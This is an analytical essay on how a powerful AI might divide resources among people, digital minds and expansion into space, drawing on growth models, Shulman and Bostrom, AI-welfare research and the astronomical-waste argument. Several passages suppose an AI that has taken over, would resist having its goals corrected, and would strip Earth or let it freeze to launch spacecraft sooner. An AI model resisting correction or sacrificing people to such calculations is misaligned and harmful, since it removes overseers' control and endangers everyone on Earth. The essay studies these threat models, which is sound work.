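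But in a growing economy, discounting the future leaves more for the people alive now. With logarithmic utility the human share of output is $\rho/a$, so cutting the discount rate from 2% to 1% halves the share to 2.9%. At 0.1% a year, roughly the rate in the Stern Review on climate change, people would get 0.3% of output. At zero there is no best plan, because the AI could always improve a plan by making people wait longer to consume. With $\theta = 2$ the discount rate matters much less, and people would get about 43% of output even with no discounting.

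Groth (2016), in *The Basic Representative Agent Model*, shows that when a family grows at rate $n$ and values all its members' utility, its effective discount rate is $\rho - n$. A Benthamite AI would discount in the same way. With logarithmic utility, population growth of 1% a year would reduce the share of output it leaves for people from 5.7% to 2.9%, even though there would be more people to feed. If the population grew at 2% or more, the AI would again have no best plan.

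The best reason to discount may be that later generations might not exist. Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre, in *Intergenerational justice when future worlds are uncertain*, consider an observer who adds up utilities when humanity has a probability $p$ of dying out at each date. The observer's expected total is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (1-p)^{t-1} u_t$$

which is a discounted sum, even though nobody's happiness counts for less because of when they live. They argue that this justifies only a very small discount. It also has an odd consequence for the AI. A constant 2% yearly risk of extinction, added to the existing 2% discount rate, would double the logarithmic AI's human share to 11.4%. The less the AI expected humanity to last, the more it would leave living people.

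If the economy is productive enough, this kind of discounting can fail to ensure that a best plan exists. In the example, there is no best plan if $\theta$ is below about 0.93, because growth adds utility faster than discounting removes it. Llavador and colleagues study a similar case in a model with education and capital. They find that a planner who ranks the diverging plans by which one is eventually ahead would recommend almost starving the early generations.

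Discounting has the opposite effect when resources run down instead of growing. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long (2007), in *A Mixed Bentham-Rawls Criterion for Intergenerational Equity*, describe a standard model with machines and an exhaustible resource, in which society could keep consumption constant forever. Maximising the discounted sum of utility instead makes consumption fall towards zero in the distant future, however small the discount rate. So an AI's designers can't tell whom a discount rate favours until they know whether the economy can keep growing. The same uncertainty affects how they should judge a delay in settling space.

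### Maximin across generations

Maximin can also apply across time, with the AI choosing the path on which the worst-off generation does best. In the growth model, this means keeping consumption constant at the highest level the economy can sustain. Each unit of capital produces 0.35 and needs 0.05 for replacement, which leaves 0.30, or about 86% of output, for people. The remaining 14% only maintains the capital stock, so the economy stops growing.

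HET Website's *Intertemporal Justice* explains why. When a generation saves, a utilitarian sum includes both its loss and its descendants' gain, but maximin counts only the loss because the descendants would be at least as well off as that generation anyway. If the population grew by 1% a year, the AI would also have to equip the additional people, and the human share would fall to about 83%.

Rawls refused to apply maximin between generations in this way. As Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long report, he thought it would mean "either no saving at all or not enough saving to improve social circumstances", which would be disastrous for a poor society. His alternative was a just-savings principle, which *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth* (Picchio, 2024) explains in two stages. While a society is still building just institutions, each generation saves at a rate that rises with its wealth. Once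 those institutions are secure, people only have to maintain what they inherited. The just-savings principle takes priority over improving the position of the poorest people now alive.

Suppose just institutions need twice the present output. An AI that invested half of output would reach that level in about five and a half years. People would consume 50% of output until then and could consume 86% of the doubled output afterwards. A society already rich enough to support just institutions could consume 86% immediately, as under maximin. Under the just-savings principle, the AI therefore has very little reason to expand computing in a rich society, unless its people want more.

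Those people would have a choice, because Rawls didn't think justice required endless growth. Picchio illustrates this with three policies. The first gives the poorest and richest groups 3 each, the second gives them 4 and 6, and the third gives them 5 and 12. Maximising what the poorest get would require the third. On Rawls's later account, a society may choose the second, and arguably the first, if its members would rather work less. In an automated economy people wouldn't need to work more for growth, but they might still prefer farmland and quiet to another data centre.

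Rawls's principle also has a difficulty, since the first generation saves without inheriting anything from earlier savers. He replied that each generation should follow the principle it would have wanted earlier generations to follow. Picchio accepts this approach but thinks that parties who reasoned this way would choose a principle that required continual growth, which Rawls was trying to avoid.

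Maximin can also allow some saving if we assume that parents care about their children. But the economists Kenneth Arrow and Partha Dasgupta found that later generations may abandon such plans. The first generation might choose a path that favours its children and grandchildren at the expense of more distant descendants. Once the grandchildren are in charge, they change the plan because they care more about their own children than the first generation did. HET Website reports that Guillermo Calvo later proved that a consistent plan is possible in a standard growth model. Hibbard's AI, which relearns people's values at regular intervals, could have the same problem, because each new set of raters might abandon investments that the previous set had approved.

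The fast growth in the example also changes who the worst-off generation is. If generations overlap, people can save when young and enjoy the proceeds when old, so maximin over whole lives doesn't necessarily rule out saving. On the 46% path, consumption overtakes its level under the no-growth plan after four and a half years, and anyone who lives more than about eight years consumes more in total than they would have without growth. People who die sooner consume less, but the AI could partly compensate them by giving them a larger share of consumption from the start.

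Llavador and colleagues study how to divide a fixed stock of a good among generations when extinction is possible and nobody can produce more of the good. They prove that a maximin planner, who maximises the expected utility of the worst-off generation, divides the stock exactly as a discounted utilitarian would. Since later generations may never exist, neither planner gives them more than earlier ones. The last generation to live is therefore always the worst off, and both planners maximise the same sum. With utility equal to the square root of consumption and a 10% risk of extinction per generation, they would divide 100 units into 19 for the first generation, 15.4 for the second, 12.5 for the third, and so on. In a productive economy, the two planners can make completely different choices. Where the utilitarian sum diverges, the maximin planner ignores the risk of extinction and gives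 every generation the same utility.

Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long propose a compromise, a weighted average of the discounted sum and the utility of the worst-off generation. In the logarithmic example, if the two get equal weight and the discounted sum is scaled so that a constant level of utility scores the same on both, people would start with 53% of output instead of 6%. Their consumption would stay flat for about ten years while output grew roughly ninefold, and would then rise by 28% a year. The human share would fall to 6% by the end of those ten years, but nobody would have to live on 6% of the original output.

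### Goods missing from the objective

In all these calculations, the AI knows what people need. Growiec and Prettner also describe cases in which it doesn't. In one, people need two kinds of good, so that $C = C_1 + C_2$, but the AI's objective includes only the first:

$$\max \int e^{-\rho t}\, u(C_1)\, dt, \qquad \dot K = Y - C_1 - C_2 - \delta K$$

The second good could be fresh water, a particular nutrient or breathable air. Providing it uses up resources and adds nothing to the AI's score, so the AI provides as little as possible, usually none. The AI could leave people 46% of output and still kill them, because all of it would be the first good. If the technology for separating the two goods doesn't exist yet, people live normally until the AI invents it.

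The AI's objective has to reflect that people need both goods, so adding the missing good to the sum wouldn't be enough. If the AI maximises $u(C_1 + C_2)$, it treats a litre of water as interchangeable with a gadget that takes the same resources to make, and it could still provide only gadgets. With utility $\log C_1 + 0.01\log C_2$ instead, the AI would never cut the second good to zero, but it would devote only about 1% of consumption to it, which could still be too little to live on.

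This case comes from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). In its model, a person cares about $L$ features of the world, resources are limited, and the AI's reward depends on only $J$ of those features, where $J < L$. The paper gives the exact conditions under which pursuing such a reward indefinitely makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. A more capable AI makes the problem worse because it is better at moving resources away from the features its reward leaves out.

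An objective can also include too much. If the AI counts an addictive drug or a useful but deadly bacterium as consumption, it will produce the thing for people's benefit. Safety can be missing too. In one of the paper's cases, the yearly risk of extinction is $\varepsilon \log C$, and an AI with fixed values doesn't spend anything on reducing it. Starting from subsistence, humanity's expected lifespan is then

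$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2\varepsilon g}}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that is about 75 years if consumption grows by 28% a year and 106 years if it grows by 14%. An AI that ignored this risk would count only the benefits of faster growth.

Designers can't write down everything that matters. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares an AI's objective to a business contract, which leaves some situations out because covering them all would be impossible or too expensive. The parties often leave gaps on purpose and renegotiate when they know more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that updating an AI's objective over time can similarly lead to better results. In the growth model, though, people can't correct the AI once it has taken over, and an AI pursuing its present goals has a reason to resist new ones. Before the takeover, its designers would have to build it to accept corrections.

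The form of the human share also matters. If the AI decides which goods people receive, they won't receive anything its objective leaves out. If it gives people energy and machines to use as they choose, they can produce water themselves, but they couldn't do much about the air if the AI's factories made it unbreathable.

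## Shulman and Bostrom on sharing resources with digital minds

In the growth model, hardware matters only for what it produces for people. If the hardware runs minds with interests of their own, those minds have a claim on the energy too. Shulman and Bostrom argue that such minds could benefit much more than people from each unit of resources, and that most popular moral views would therefore support giving them a very large share. They also describe a compromise in which people keep only 0.01% of all resources and still get most of what they want.

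### Routes to a super-beneficiary

Shulman and Bostrom describe both super-beneficiaries, which get far more well-being from resources than humans do, and super-patients, which have a higher moral status than humans. A super-patient's interests count for more than a human's even when they are no stronger. Some philosophers think super-patients are impossible because humans already have full moral status, which nothing can exceed. Shulman and Bostrom therefore rely mainly on super-beneficiaries, which need only the same moral status as humans.

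The simplest route is copying. Software can reproduce as fast as someone can supply hardware, so digital minds could outnumber people within a fraction of a human lifetime. They could also live cheaply, because they don't need housing or transport and don't fall ill. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum post, points out that large numbers don't make any single mind more efficient. Copying increases the total claim of digital minds, but their advantage per unit of energy must have another source. According to the post, the paper also gives little evidence for the low living costs, apart from the falling price of hardware.

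Digital minds might think thousands or perhaps even millions of times faster than people. A mind that fits a thousand years of experience into one calendar year gets a thousand years of benefit. Faster thinking takes more hardware, at first roughly in proportion, so speed doesn't necessarily make each unit of hardware produce more benefit. But speed lets one individual keep benefiting from additional hardware long after a human would have run out of uses for it.

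Designers could also change how much pleasure a mind feels. Boredom and tolerance reduce human pleasure, and a digital mind might have neither. Its pleasures might also be more intense. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal affects those chances nearly as much, so natural selection favored extreme pain more than extreme pleasure. Designers could make a mind that feels pleasure as intense as the pain of the worst torture.

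If well-being consists in getting what you want, a designer could build minds that are easy to satisfy. For example, a mind that wants at least fourteen stars to exist already has what it wants. Under some theories, satisfying such odd preferences doesn't count towards well-being, but a digital mind could want friendship and knowledge and find both in a virtual world. Giving minds superhumanly strong preferences is a less certain way to increase well-being, because comparing the strength of preferences across minds requires a common scale.

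Other theories say that a good life contains certain goods, such as achievement or moral virtue, whatever the person feels about them. A digital mind could pursue ever more elaborate projects without losing motivation, and could behave perfectly from its first day. Finally, there is no obvious reason why human-sized minds should produce the most welfare from given resources. If welfare rises more slowly than resource use as minds get larger, vast numbers of tiny minds would produce the most, and if it rises faster, a few giant ones would.

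Several of these routes depend on a particular theory of well-being, and some may be impossible, but Shulman and Bostrom argue that only one has to work.

### 120 months of digital life

To illustrate how little energy digital minds might need, Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, a total of 120 months of digital life. The figure is hypothetical, but it shows how each allocation rule works when efficiency differs greatly.

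Suppose the AI has 100 units of energy. Each unit supports one month of life for people or 120 months for digital minds, and all months of life are equally good. If people receive $x$ units, they get $x$ months, and digital minds get $120(100-x)$ months. The table treats people as one party and digital minds as the other.

| Rule | Human share |
|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 0 |
| Concave, α = 1/2 | 0.8 |
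| Nash, no-agreement point zero | 50 |
| Concave, α = 2 | 91.6 |
| Maximin | 99.2 |

Maximizing the sum leaves people with nothing, because each unit of energy moved from them to digital minds removes one month and adds 120. Maximin gives people nearly all the energy, since they need 120 times as much as digital minds to reach the same total.

But maximin normally protects the worst-off individual rather than the worst-off group, and that individual could be a digital mind. If companies replaced digital minds as routinely as they replace old software, many could be deleted within weeks of being created, even though they were psychologically mature and capable of living for centuries. Shulman and Bostrom think such a mind might have an especially strong claim to more time.

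Suppose a person has lived for 40 years, or 480 months, and ten digital minds have lived for one month each. If the length of a life is what matters, maximin gives energy to the digital minds until they have also had 480 months. This takes

$$\frac{10 \times 479}{120} \approx 39.9 \text{ units}$$

which would have kept the person alive for more than three years. If companies keep creating minds and scheduling them for deletion, there will always be someone with less than 480 months, and the person may never get any energy. Measuring how well off everyone is now could reverse the result, since a hungry person is worse off than a contented mind with a week to live. The AI could also avoid much of the problem by refusing to create minds that would die young.

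### The utility monster

The philosopher Robert Nozick described a being like this in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism. His "utility monster" gains more from any sacrifice than others lose by making it, so the theory seems to require people to give it everything. Another philosopher, Derek Parfit, found it hard to imagine a life millions of times better than the best human one, but easy to imagine millions of extra lives. An AI that could copy minds using few resources could create a utility monster made up of many individuals with fairly ordinary lives.

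Shulman and Bostrom argue that rejecting utilitarianism does not avoid this objection, because the problem also arises from equal welfare payments, equal votes and the freedom to have children.

Suppose a state distributes 1,000 units of energy a month equally among 500 people. Each receives two units, twice what a person needs to survive. If 1,500 digital minds then qualify for the same payment, everyone receives half a unit, which is half of what a person needs and 60 times what a digital mind needs. The people starve even though the state only made equal payments and did not add up utilities.

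*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* replies that equal treatment doesn't require equal payments. Many countries pay disability benefits that other citizens can't claim, and few people consider this unfair. If the state paid everyone according to need, it would spend 500 units on the people and only 12.5 on the digital minds. This solves the problem at first, but 60,000 digital minds would use up the whole budget, and cheap copying could produce that many quickly. Paying according to need therefore requires either a limit on copying or priority for people.

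Voting raises the same problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that one vote per AI instance would give most political power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest. Those beings could then change the tax system and property law in their own favour.

To defend limits on copying, Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could make a baby every few minutes by putting garden waste into a machine. They think societies would soon restrict reproduction, perhaps with quotas or by requiring parents to deposit enough money to support each child. Likewise, if someone made 999 copies of herself, she and each copy might get only a thousandth of a vote. If such rules would be acceptable for humans with these abilities, similar rules could be acceptable for digital minds.

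### A reserve of 0.01%

The paper then compares three policies:

- **A:** people get 100% of resources.
- **B:** super-beneficiaries get 100%.
- **C:** super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and people get 0.01%.

For a total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, C is about 99.99% as good as B. Shulman and Bostrom think C may also be more than 90% as good as A from an ordinary human perspective, because digital minds could make the world so rich that 0.01% of its resources would be far more than humanity has today.

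The compromise works because total welfare grows in proportion to resources, while the benefit to any one person may level off. One ten-thousandth of the resources adds very little to total welfare, but it could give people long, healthy and comfortable lives.

C is even more attractive if nobody knows which side will prevail. If each side counts losing as zero, utilitarians should prefer C to a gamble on B unless they are more than 99.99% sure of winning, and on the paper's figures, people should prefer C to a gamble on A unless they are more than about 90% sure. An AI uncertain about morality could also choose C as a hedge, because C does well on both views.

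The paper doesn't give enough support for the 90% figure. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* notes that great wealth alone doesn't establish it, because the value of the reserve depends on how quickly the value of additional resources falls. In the table, $c$ is what people have as a multiple of subsistence. The last two columns show the share of A's value that people would keep under C, for two sizes of the total stock.

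| People's utility | Stock = 10⁶ × subsistence | Stock = 10⁴⁰ × subsistence |
|---|---|---|
| $2 - 2/\sqrt{c}$ | 90% | almost 100% |
| $\log c$ | 33% | 90% |
| $\sqrt{c}$ | 1% | 1% |
| $c$ | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The first function, from Growiec and Prettner's baseline, has a ceiling, so the reserve gives people 90% of the utility they would get from the whole stock once that stock is about a million times what they need to subsist. With logarithmic utility, the stock has to be 10⁴⁰ times subsistence to reach the same 90%. With square-root utility, the reserve gives people only 1%, however rich the world becomes. The compromise therefore works only if returns diminish very quickly.

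### Human values that don't level off

For some human aims, the benefit of more resources might never level off. A person who wants as many human descendants as possible can always use more energy. So can someone who uploads her mind to a computer and wants to live through as many years as possible, because her total experience could grow almost in proportion to her hardware. According to the forum post, the idea that human benefits level off is also in some tension with Bostrom's earlier paper "Astronomical Waste", which suggests that people in a technologically advanced world might discover new, resource-intensive ways to live much better lives.

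For people with such aims, C could be worth only 0.01% as much as A, so they would have little reason to accept it unless they expected to lose otherwise. If both they and the digital minds valued resources in strict proportion to the amount they received, the Nash rule with a no-agreement point of zero would give each side half.

Other aims depend on what happens to the resources that people don't get. Someone who cares about humanity's standing relative to other minds may object if humans own only a ten-thousandth of the world, however comfortably they live. Someone who wants distant planets to remain untouched gains nothing from a richer Earth. Reserving a larger share for humans would help the first person but might not help the second.

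Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, repeat the three policies but add several possible minimums for people. They consider the case for each one plausible but weaker than the case for the one before:

- Everyone gets access to at least a fantastically good life.
- Everyone gets at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe.
- Humanity as it exists now controls a significant fraction, such as 10%, with broad distribution.

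One quadrillionth of the total for each of eight billion people adds up to 0.0008%, about a twelfth of the reserve in C. The 10% minimum is a thousand times as large as that reserve. Someone whose utility rises in proportion to resources would much prefer 10%, and a total utilitarian would still get about 90% of the best outcome. The right size for the reserve depends on how many people have such aims and how much weight the AI gives them. It also depends on the physical resources needed to keep the reserve, especially if people want to keep a particular place such as Earth.

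### Prior claims

People were here first, and they can decide whether to create digital minds at all. Even if these minds would have an overwhelming claim to resources once they existed, that claim may give nobody a duty to create them. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has argued that people have reason not to create beings whose claims would dominate their own. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, recommend AI systems with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. An AI that followed this advice would keep using computation as a means to human ends. A total utilitarian might call that a catastrophe, because it would give up most of the well-being the future could contain.

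One argument for keeping resources with humans is that morality is about making people happy rather than creating happy people. Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict version of this view would give us no reason to protect future generations from climate change. But *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that you can deny that creating happy people is good without accepting that an action must benefit a particular person to be good. On that view, creating digital minds could be morally neutral even though climate change is bad.

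Once the minds exist, this defence no longer helps, but people might appeal to ownership instead. Many moral theories let owners keep their possessions even if someone else would benefit more from them, and forbid others to take them. This would protect a farmer whose land is a good site for a data centre. But it protects only what people already own. If they own 100 units of resources on Earth and the AI later acquires a million units in space, ownership determines who gets only about 0.01% of the total.

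Arriving first gives humans only a weak claim to the remaining resources. Children, like digital minds, arrive later, and a rule that gave everything to earlier arrivals would leave them dependent on their elders' generosity. States favour their own citizens over needier foreigners, so humans might similarly favour their own community. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used such reasoning to justify racial oppression. A digital assistant or digital factory worker might also belong to someone's community more than a human stranger on another continent does.

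Shulman and Bostrom propose that two beings with the same abilities and conscious experience should have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. Equal status still allows unequal treatment when needs or past promises differ. It could also allow special protection for humans as an expensive minority, as many societies protect the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family.

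### Keeping the agreement

An agreement to leave people 0.01% of resources gives them little protection if digital minds can cancel it once they outnumber humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds so that a large majority want to keep the agreement and would pass that wish on to their successors. This raises the question of whether the minds' consent counts if a designer built it in.

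Many people would object to engineering a child's genes to make her obedient. The paper identifies two ways in which designing an obedient digital mind might be different. A programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, because there may be no natural default to leave alone. A human child might also have deeper wishes that conflict with the engineered desire to obey, whereas a designer might be able to build a digital mind without such a conflict.

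Bostrom and Shulman are more cautious about consent in their later work. They warn that one unusually compliant mind could copy itself to form an enormous exploited underclass, with every copy agreeing to its treatment. They also advise against creating minds that would probably suffer, even if those minds would be glad to exist. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that the danger of creating AI systems that threaten humanity interacts with the danger of mistreating systems that deserve moral concern. Building minds to respect a human reserve helps protect humanity, but it may also add to the danger of mistreatment, depending partly on how good the minds' lives are under the agreement.

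### Do AI systems have welfare?

Digital minds have these claims on resources only if they have welfare, meaning that things can go better or worse for them. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes such minds as still largely hypothetical.

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median expert thought that such systems were 90% likely to be possible in principle, 20% likely to exist by 2030 and 50% likely by 2050. By median estimates, their combined capacity for welfare could match that of a billion humans within five years of the first one. But most experts doubted that minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity would contribute much to total welfare within ten years. These answers suggest that, at least early on, large claims are more likely to come from copying than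 from individual minds with extraordinary lives. Caviola and Saad caution that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider the subject important.

The experts also disagreed about whether digital minds' welfare would be positive or negative overall. If it were negative, the 120 months of life per unit would count against running them, and all the energy would go to people under this calculation.

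Evidence about existing systems is harder to interpret. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) argued that AI welfare was a realistic possibility in the near future, but did not claim that any system had it. Berg's *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today* (2025) went further, arguing that dismissing the possibility was no longer tenable.

Asharq Al-Awsat's *هل يتسبب التعامل مع الذكاء الاصطناعي ككيان واعٍ في تفاقم خطورته؟* describes an experiment by Berg and a colleague. They used phrases expressing feelings such as contentment or fear to find matching patterns of activity inside language models. They then triggered these patterns while the models processed descriptions of two arbitrary environments. When asked which environment they preferred, the models tended to choose the one paired with the positive pattern, even when the text was identical. Berg says this shows an internal state affecting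 behaviour, but not that the models feel anything. The neuroscientist Anil Seth finds the result unsurprising, because models learn from human writing how people describe emotions and react to them.

Other researchers study "functional" welfare, meaning states that work like good or bad feelings whether or not anyone experiences them. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) proposes checking whether different measures agree and whether a state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. The paper argues that such states matter for safety even if AI systems have no moral status. But moral status is the main issue in dividing resources. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, told Fortune (2026) that a study of functional well-being was interesting but left it unclear whether AI systems were genuine welfare subjects.

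Sceptics reject even a small claim for current systems. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, says that AIs don't feel or suffer, and that training them to think they might would make them harder to control. His main target is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and treats their moral status as uncertain. Hoel and Aguirre think that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of their architecture. They add that even a conscious system might lack the unified, lasting experience that they consider necessary for personhood. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that no clear evidence yet settles whether models are welfare subjects.

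An AI that simply added up expected welfare would favour digital minds even at a low chance that they have welfare. If one unit of resources supports either 120 good months of digital life or one good month for a person, the threshold is 1 in 120, or about 0.8%. At 1%, the unit would produce 1.2 expected good months as computation, compared with one if it went to a person, so the AI would give the whole stock to systems that are 99% likely to have no welfare.

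Most people who take AI welfare seriously recommend much less than that. According to *Is AI conscious?* (2026), Sebo considers the probability of AI consciousness low but not zero, and supports small precautions such as Anthropic's plan to stop users from repeatedly treating its models cruelly. He also warns that rights for AI systems could help companies gain political and economic power. Anyone who accepts the precautions but not the transfer of the whole stock needs a rule limiting how many resources AI systems should get based on a small probability that they are conscious. One option is to set aside a small reserve for AI systems while their status is uncertain. Bostrom and Shulman suggest spending perhaps 0.1% of the cost of running an advanced AI on storing enough information to reconstruct it, so that people could later revive it and give it a better existence.

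## Expansion into space against the needs of people on Earth

An AI that planned to leave people a generous reserve could still harm them before it had acquired most of those resources. Nearly all the energy and matter within reach is in other star systems and galaxies, but the AI would have to start with Earth and the Sun, which people also need. If its designers told it to use the energy of the reachable universe to create as much human value as possible, it might strip Earth of resources to launch its first spacecraft sooner. Stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses it, so every delay wastes energy that could have supported good lives. The AI might therefore harm people even though it understood human values correctly and was acting on them. This problem is called the astronomical sacrifice dilemma. The dilemma assumes that settling space has become safe, so haste doesn't endanger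 the whole project.

### Lives lost per second

The best-known estimate of what delay costs comes from Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*. He considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, and assumes that it has about $10^{13}$ stars. Each star could power $10^{42}$ computing operations per second, and simulating one human mind takes about $10^{17}$. The number of minds that could run at once is

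$$\frac{10^{13} \times 10^{42}}{10^{17}} = 10^{38}$$

If a life lasts a century, each century of delay means $10^{38}$ fewer lives, which Bostrom converts to about $10^{29}$ lives per second. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so the exact figure is closer to $3 \times 10^{28}$. He estimates a loss of over $10^{13}$ lives per second for biological people, with ten billion living around each star.

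At $10^{29}$ lives per second, a delay of 0.08 attoseconds loses 7.9 billion lives, roughly as many as there are people on Earth. An attosecond is a billionth of a billionth of a second. Even on the biological figure, the AI could wait less than a millisecond before losing that many. It couldn't ask people to consent, since a year spent on a referendum would lose about $3 \times 10^{36}$ lives.

If the AI waits a second, the $10^{38}$ minds start a second later, but nobody dies. The estimate converts their lost running time into whole lives.

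Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should care more about making sure space is eventually settled than about settling it quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so he calculates that cutting the risk of never settling space by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. By the same calculation, if seizing Earth's resources added a one-in-a-billion risk of failure, perhaps because people fought back, it would have to bring settlement forward by at least a year to be worthwhile. An AI that nobody could resist might not face even that risk. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* notes that writers often use the phrase for the loss from failing to expand at all, although Bostrom uses it for the loss from delay.

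### The same loss as a fraction

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how much of the universe a civilisation could ever reach. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so distant galaxies keep moving out of range. A spacecraft that left now at almost the speed of light could reach galaxies that are currently up to 16.5 billion light-years away. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gets 16.6 billion from the formula

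$$R_{max} = \int_{t_0}^{\infty} \frac{dt}{a(t)}$$

where $t_0$ is the present, $a(t)$ is the scale of space relative to today, and distances are in light-years. This radius shrinks by about one light-year per year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the yearly loss is about $3/(16.5 \text{ billion})$, or one part in 5.5 billion.

Ord estimates that each year of delay in expanding into space would lose roughly one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies, or about three out of 20 billion. A delay of a million years would lose about 0.02% of them, and a delay of a billion years about 20%. These percentages hardly change if spacecraft travel at only 2% of the speed of light.

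The absolute numbers vary much more between estimates. *Superintelligence 8*, which summarises a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book, gives the total endowment of space as at least $10^{58}$ simulated human lives. If one part in five billion of that were lost each year, the loss would be about $6 \times 10^{40}$ lives per second, some 600 billion times the figure for the Virgo Supercluster.

Ord argues that the relative loss is what matters for most purposes, so a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves spacecraft speeds, the chance of success or the quality of what settlers achieve by even one part in five billion. He had used the same figure in *The precipice* (2020) to argue against a desperate rush into space. The online essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that humanity might keep far more of the universe if it waited perhaps 1,000 years before an intelligence explosion.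 At Ord's rate, the relative loss from that wait would be one part in five million.

The dilemma remains even though the fraction is small. If waiting only improves the lives of people now on Earth, an AI that adds up lives will compare those eight billion lives with the full $3 \times 10^{28}$ lost each second it waits.

### The price of sparing Earth

The AI might surround the Sun with solar collectors. To keep Earth alive, it would have to leave a gap for sunlight. Earth has radius $R$ and is at distance $d$ from the Sun, so it intercepts

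$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

of the Sun's output, or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Suppose the AI needs ten years of the Sun's full output to launch its spacecraft. Leaving Earth its sunlight would make the launch take 0.14 seconds longer. That would cost about one part in a billion billion of the reachable universe, or, at $10^{29}$ lives per second, more than a billion billion times the present population.

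The gap also has to follow Earth around the Sun. If the collectors can't steer out of the way, the AI has to leave a ring open along Earth's whole orbit. The ring would let through about 4 parts in 100,000 of the Sun's output and delay the launch by nearly four hours.

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that AIs that don't care about people wouldn't leave Earth its sunlight just because it is a tiny share of the Sun's output. The essay compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. That is about the same share of his wealth as Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output, but he won't give it to you. The essay estimates that 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth, would keep everyone's bodies running, but an AI would supply it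 only if it wanted to.

In the sacrifice dilemma, the AI cares about people, but it may care about them only as eight billion lives among vastly more. It would then take the sunlight, as it would take any other resource that got it into space sooner. To protect people, the AI must give their survival a value that larger numbers of lives elsewhere can't outweigh.

The sunlight an AI gives up to spare Earth may also be a smaller loss than the Sun's mass. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and that an AI would need this mass to make computers. If the AI wanted to take the Sun apart, sparing Earth would mean leaving the Sun alone or finding people another source of light and heat. Ord counts at least $10^{21}$ stars within reach, but the Sun is the one the AI can use first.

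Early on, people's needs could take up a large share of what the AI has. Suppose its industry doubles in size every year, and it leaves a share $s$ of its starting resources to people. Its expansion is then delayed by

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{1-s} \text{ years}$$

The delay is one year if people keep half and 3.3 years if they keep 90%. The longer delay means losing about ten galaxies out of 20 billion. One suggestion in the discussion of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is that an AI in a hurry could scan everyone into digital form, use Earth's resources immediately and rebuild people's bodies later. A commenter on *On Eating the Sun* expects many people, probably the vast majority, to want to keep living on Earth in their physical bodies.

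### How fast value has to grow

The case for sacrifice depends on value growing in proportion to resources, without limit. If the Virgo Supercluster could run its $10^{38}$ minds for ten billion years, it would support $L = 10^{46}$ lives in total, and a delay of one second would lose about three parts in $10^{18}$ of them. In the table, $N$ is the present population of eight billion. Each function is scaled so that one extra life is worth 1 when there are $N$ lives, and the people now alive together count for eight billion.

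| Value of $L$ lives | Cost of one second's delay | Cost of one year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| $L$ | 3 × 10²⁸ | 10³⁶ |
| $2\sqrt{NL}$ | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 9 × 10¹⁷ |
| $N \ln L$ | 0.00000003 | 0.8 |
| $N(2 - N/L)$ | almost 0 | almost 0 |

With the logarithmic function, a delay would have to waste about 63% of the total to outweigh everyone now alive. The last function has a ceiling, so delay hardly matters. But diminishing returns don't always protect people. With the square root, if the collectors can steer aside, leaving Earth its sunlight loses the equivalent of about 4 billion lives, so the AI should leave it. If they can't, the four-hour delay loses the equivalent of far more than eight billion lives, and the AI should let Earth freeze.

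Bostrom says his conclusion holds if a person's welfare counts just as much when many others are happy, and if it doesn't matter when the person lives. He thinks these conditions can be relaxed as long as a significant part of what we value still adds up in this way. For example, if 1% of the AI's objective were linear and 99% logarithmic, a one-second delay would still lose the equivalent of about $3 \times 10^{26}$ lives. A designer who wanted to protect Earth through diminishing returns would therefore have to limit every part of the objective. Discounting the future heavily would also shrink the value of the far future, although it causes other problems in a growing economy.

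### Competition for the galaxies

An AI might also hurry because it has rivals. Two neighbouring civilisations could start expanding at the same time, one to fill star systems with good lives and the other only to spread. If every resource spent on welfare slowed the first civilisation down, the second might take almost everything.

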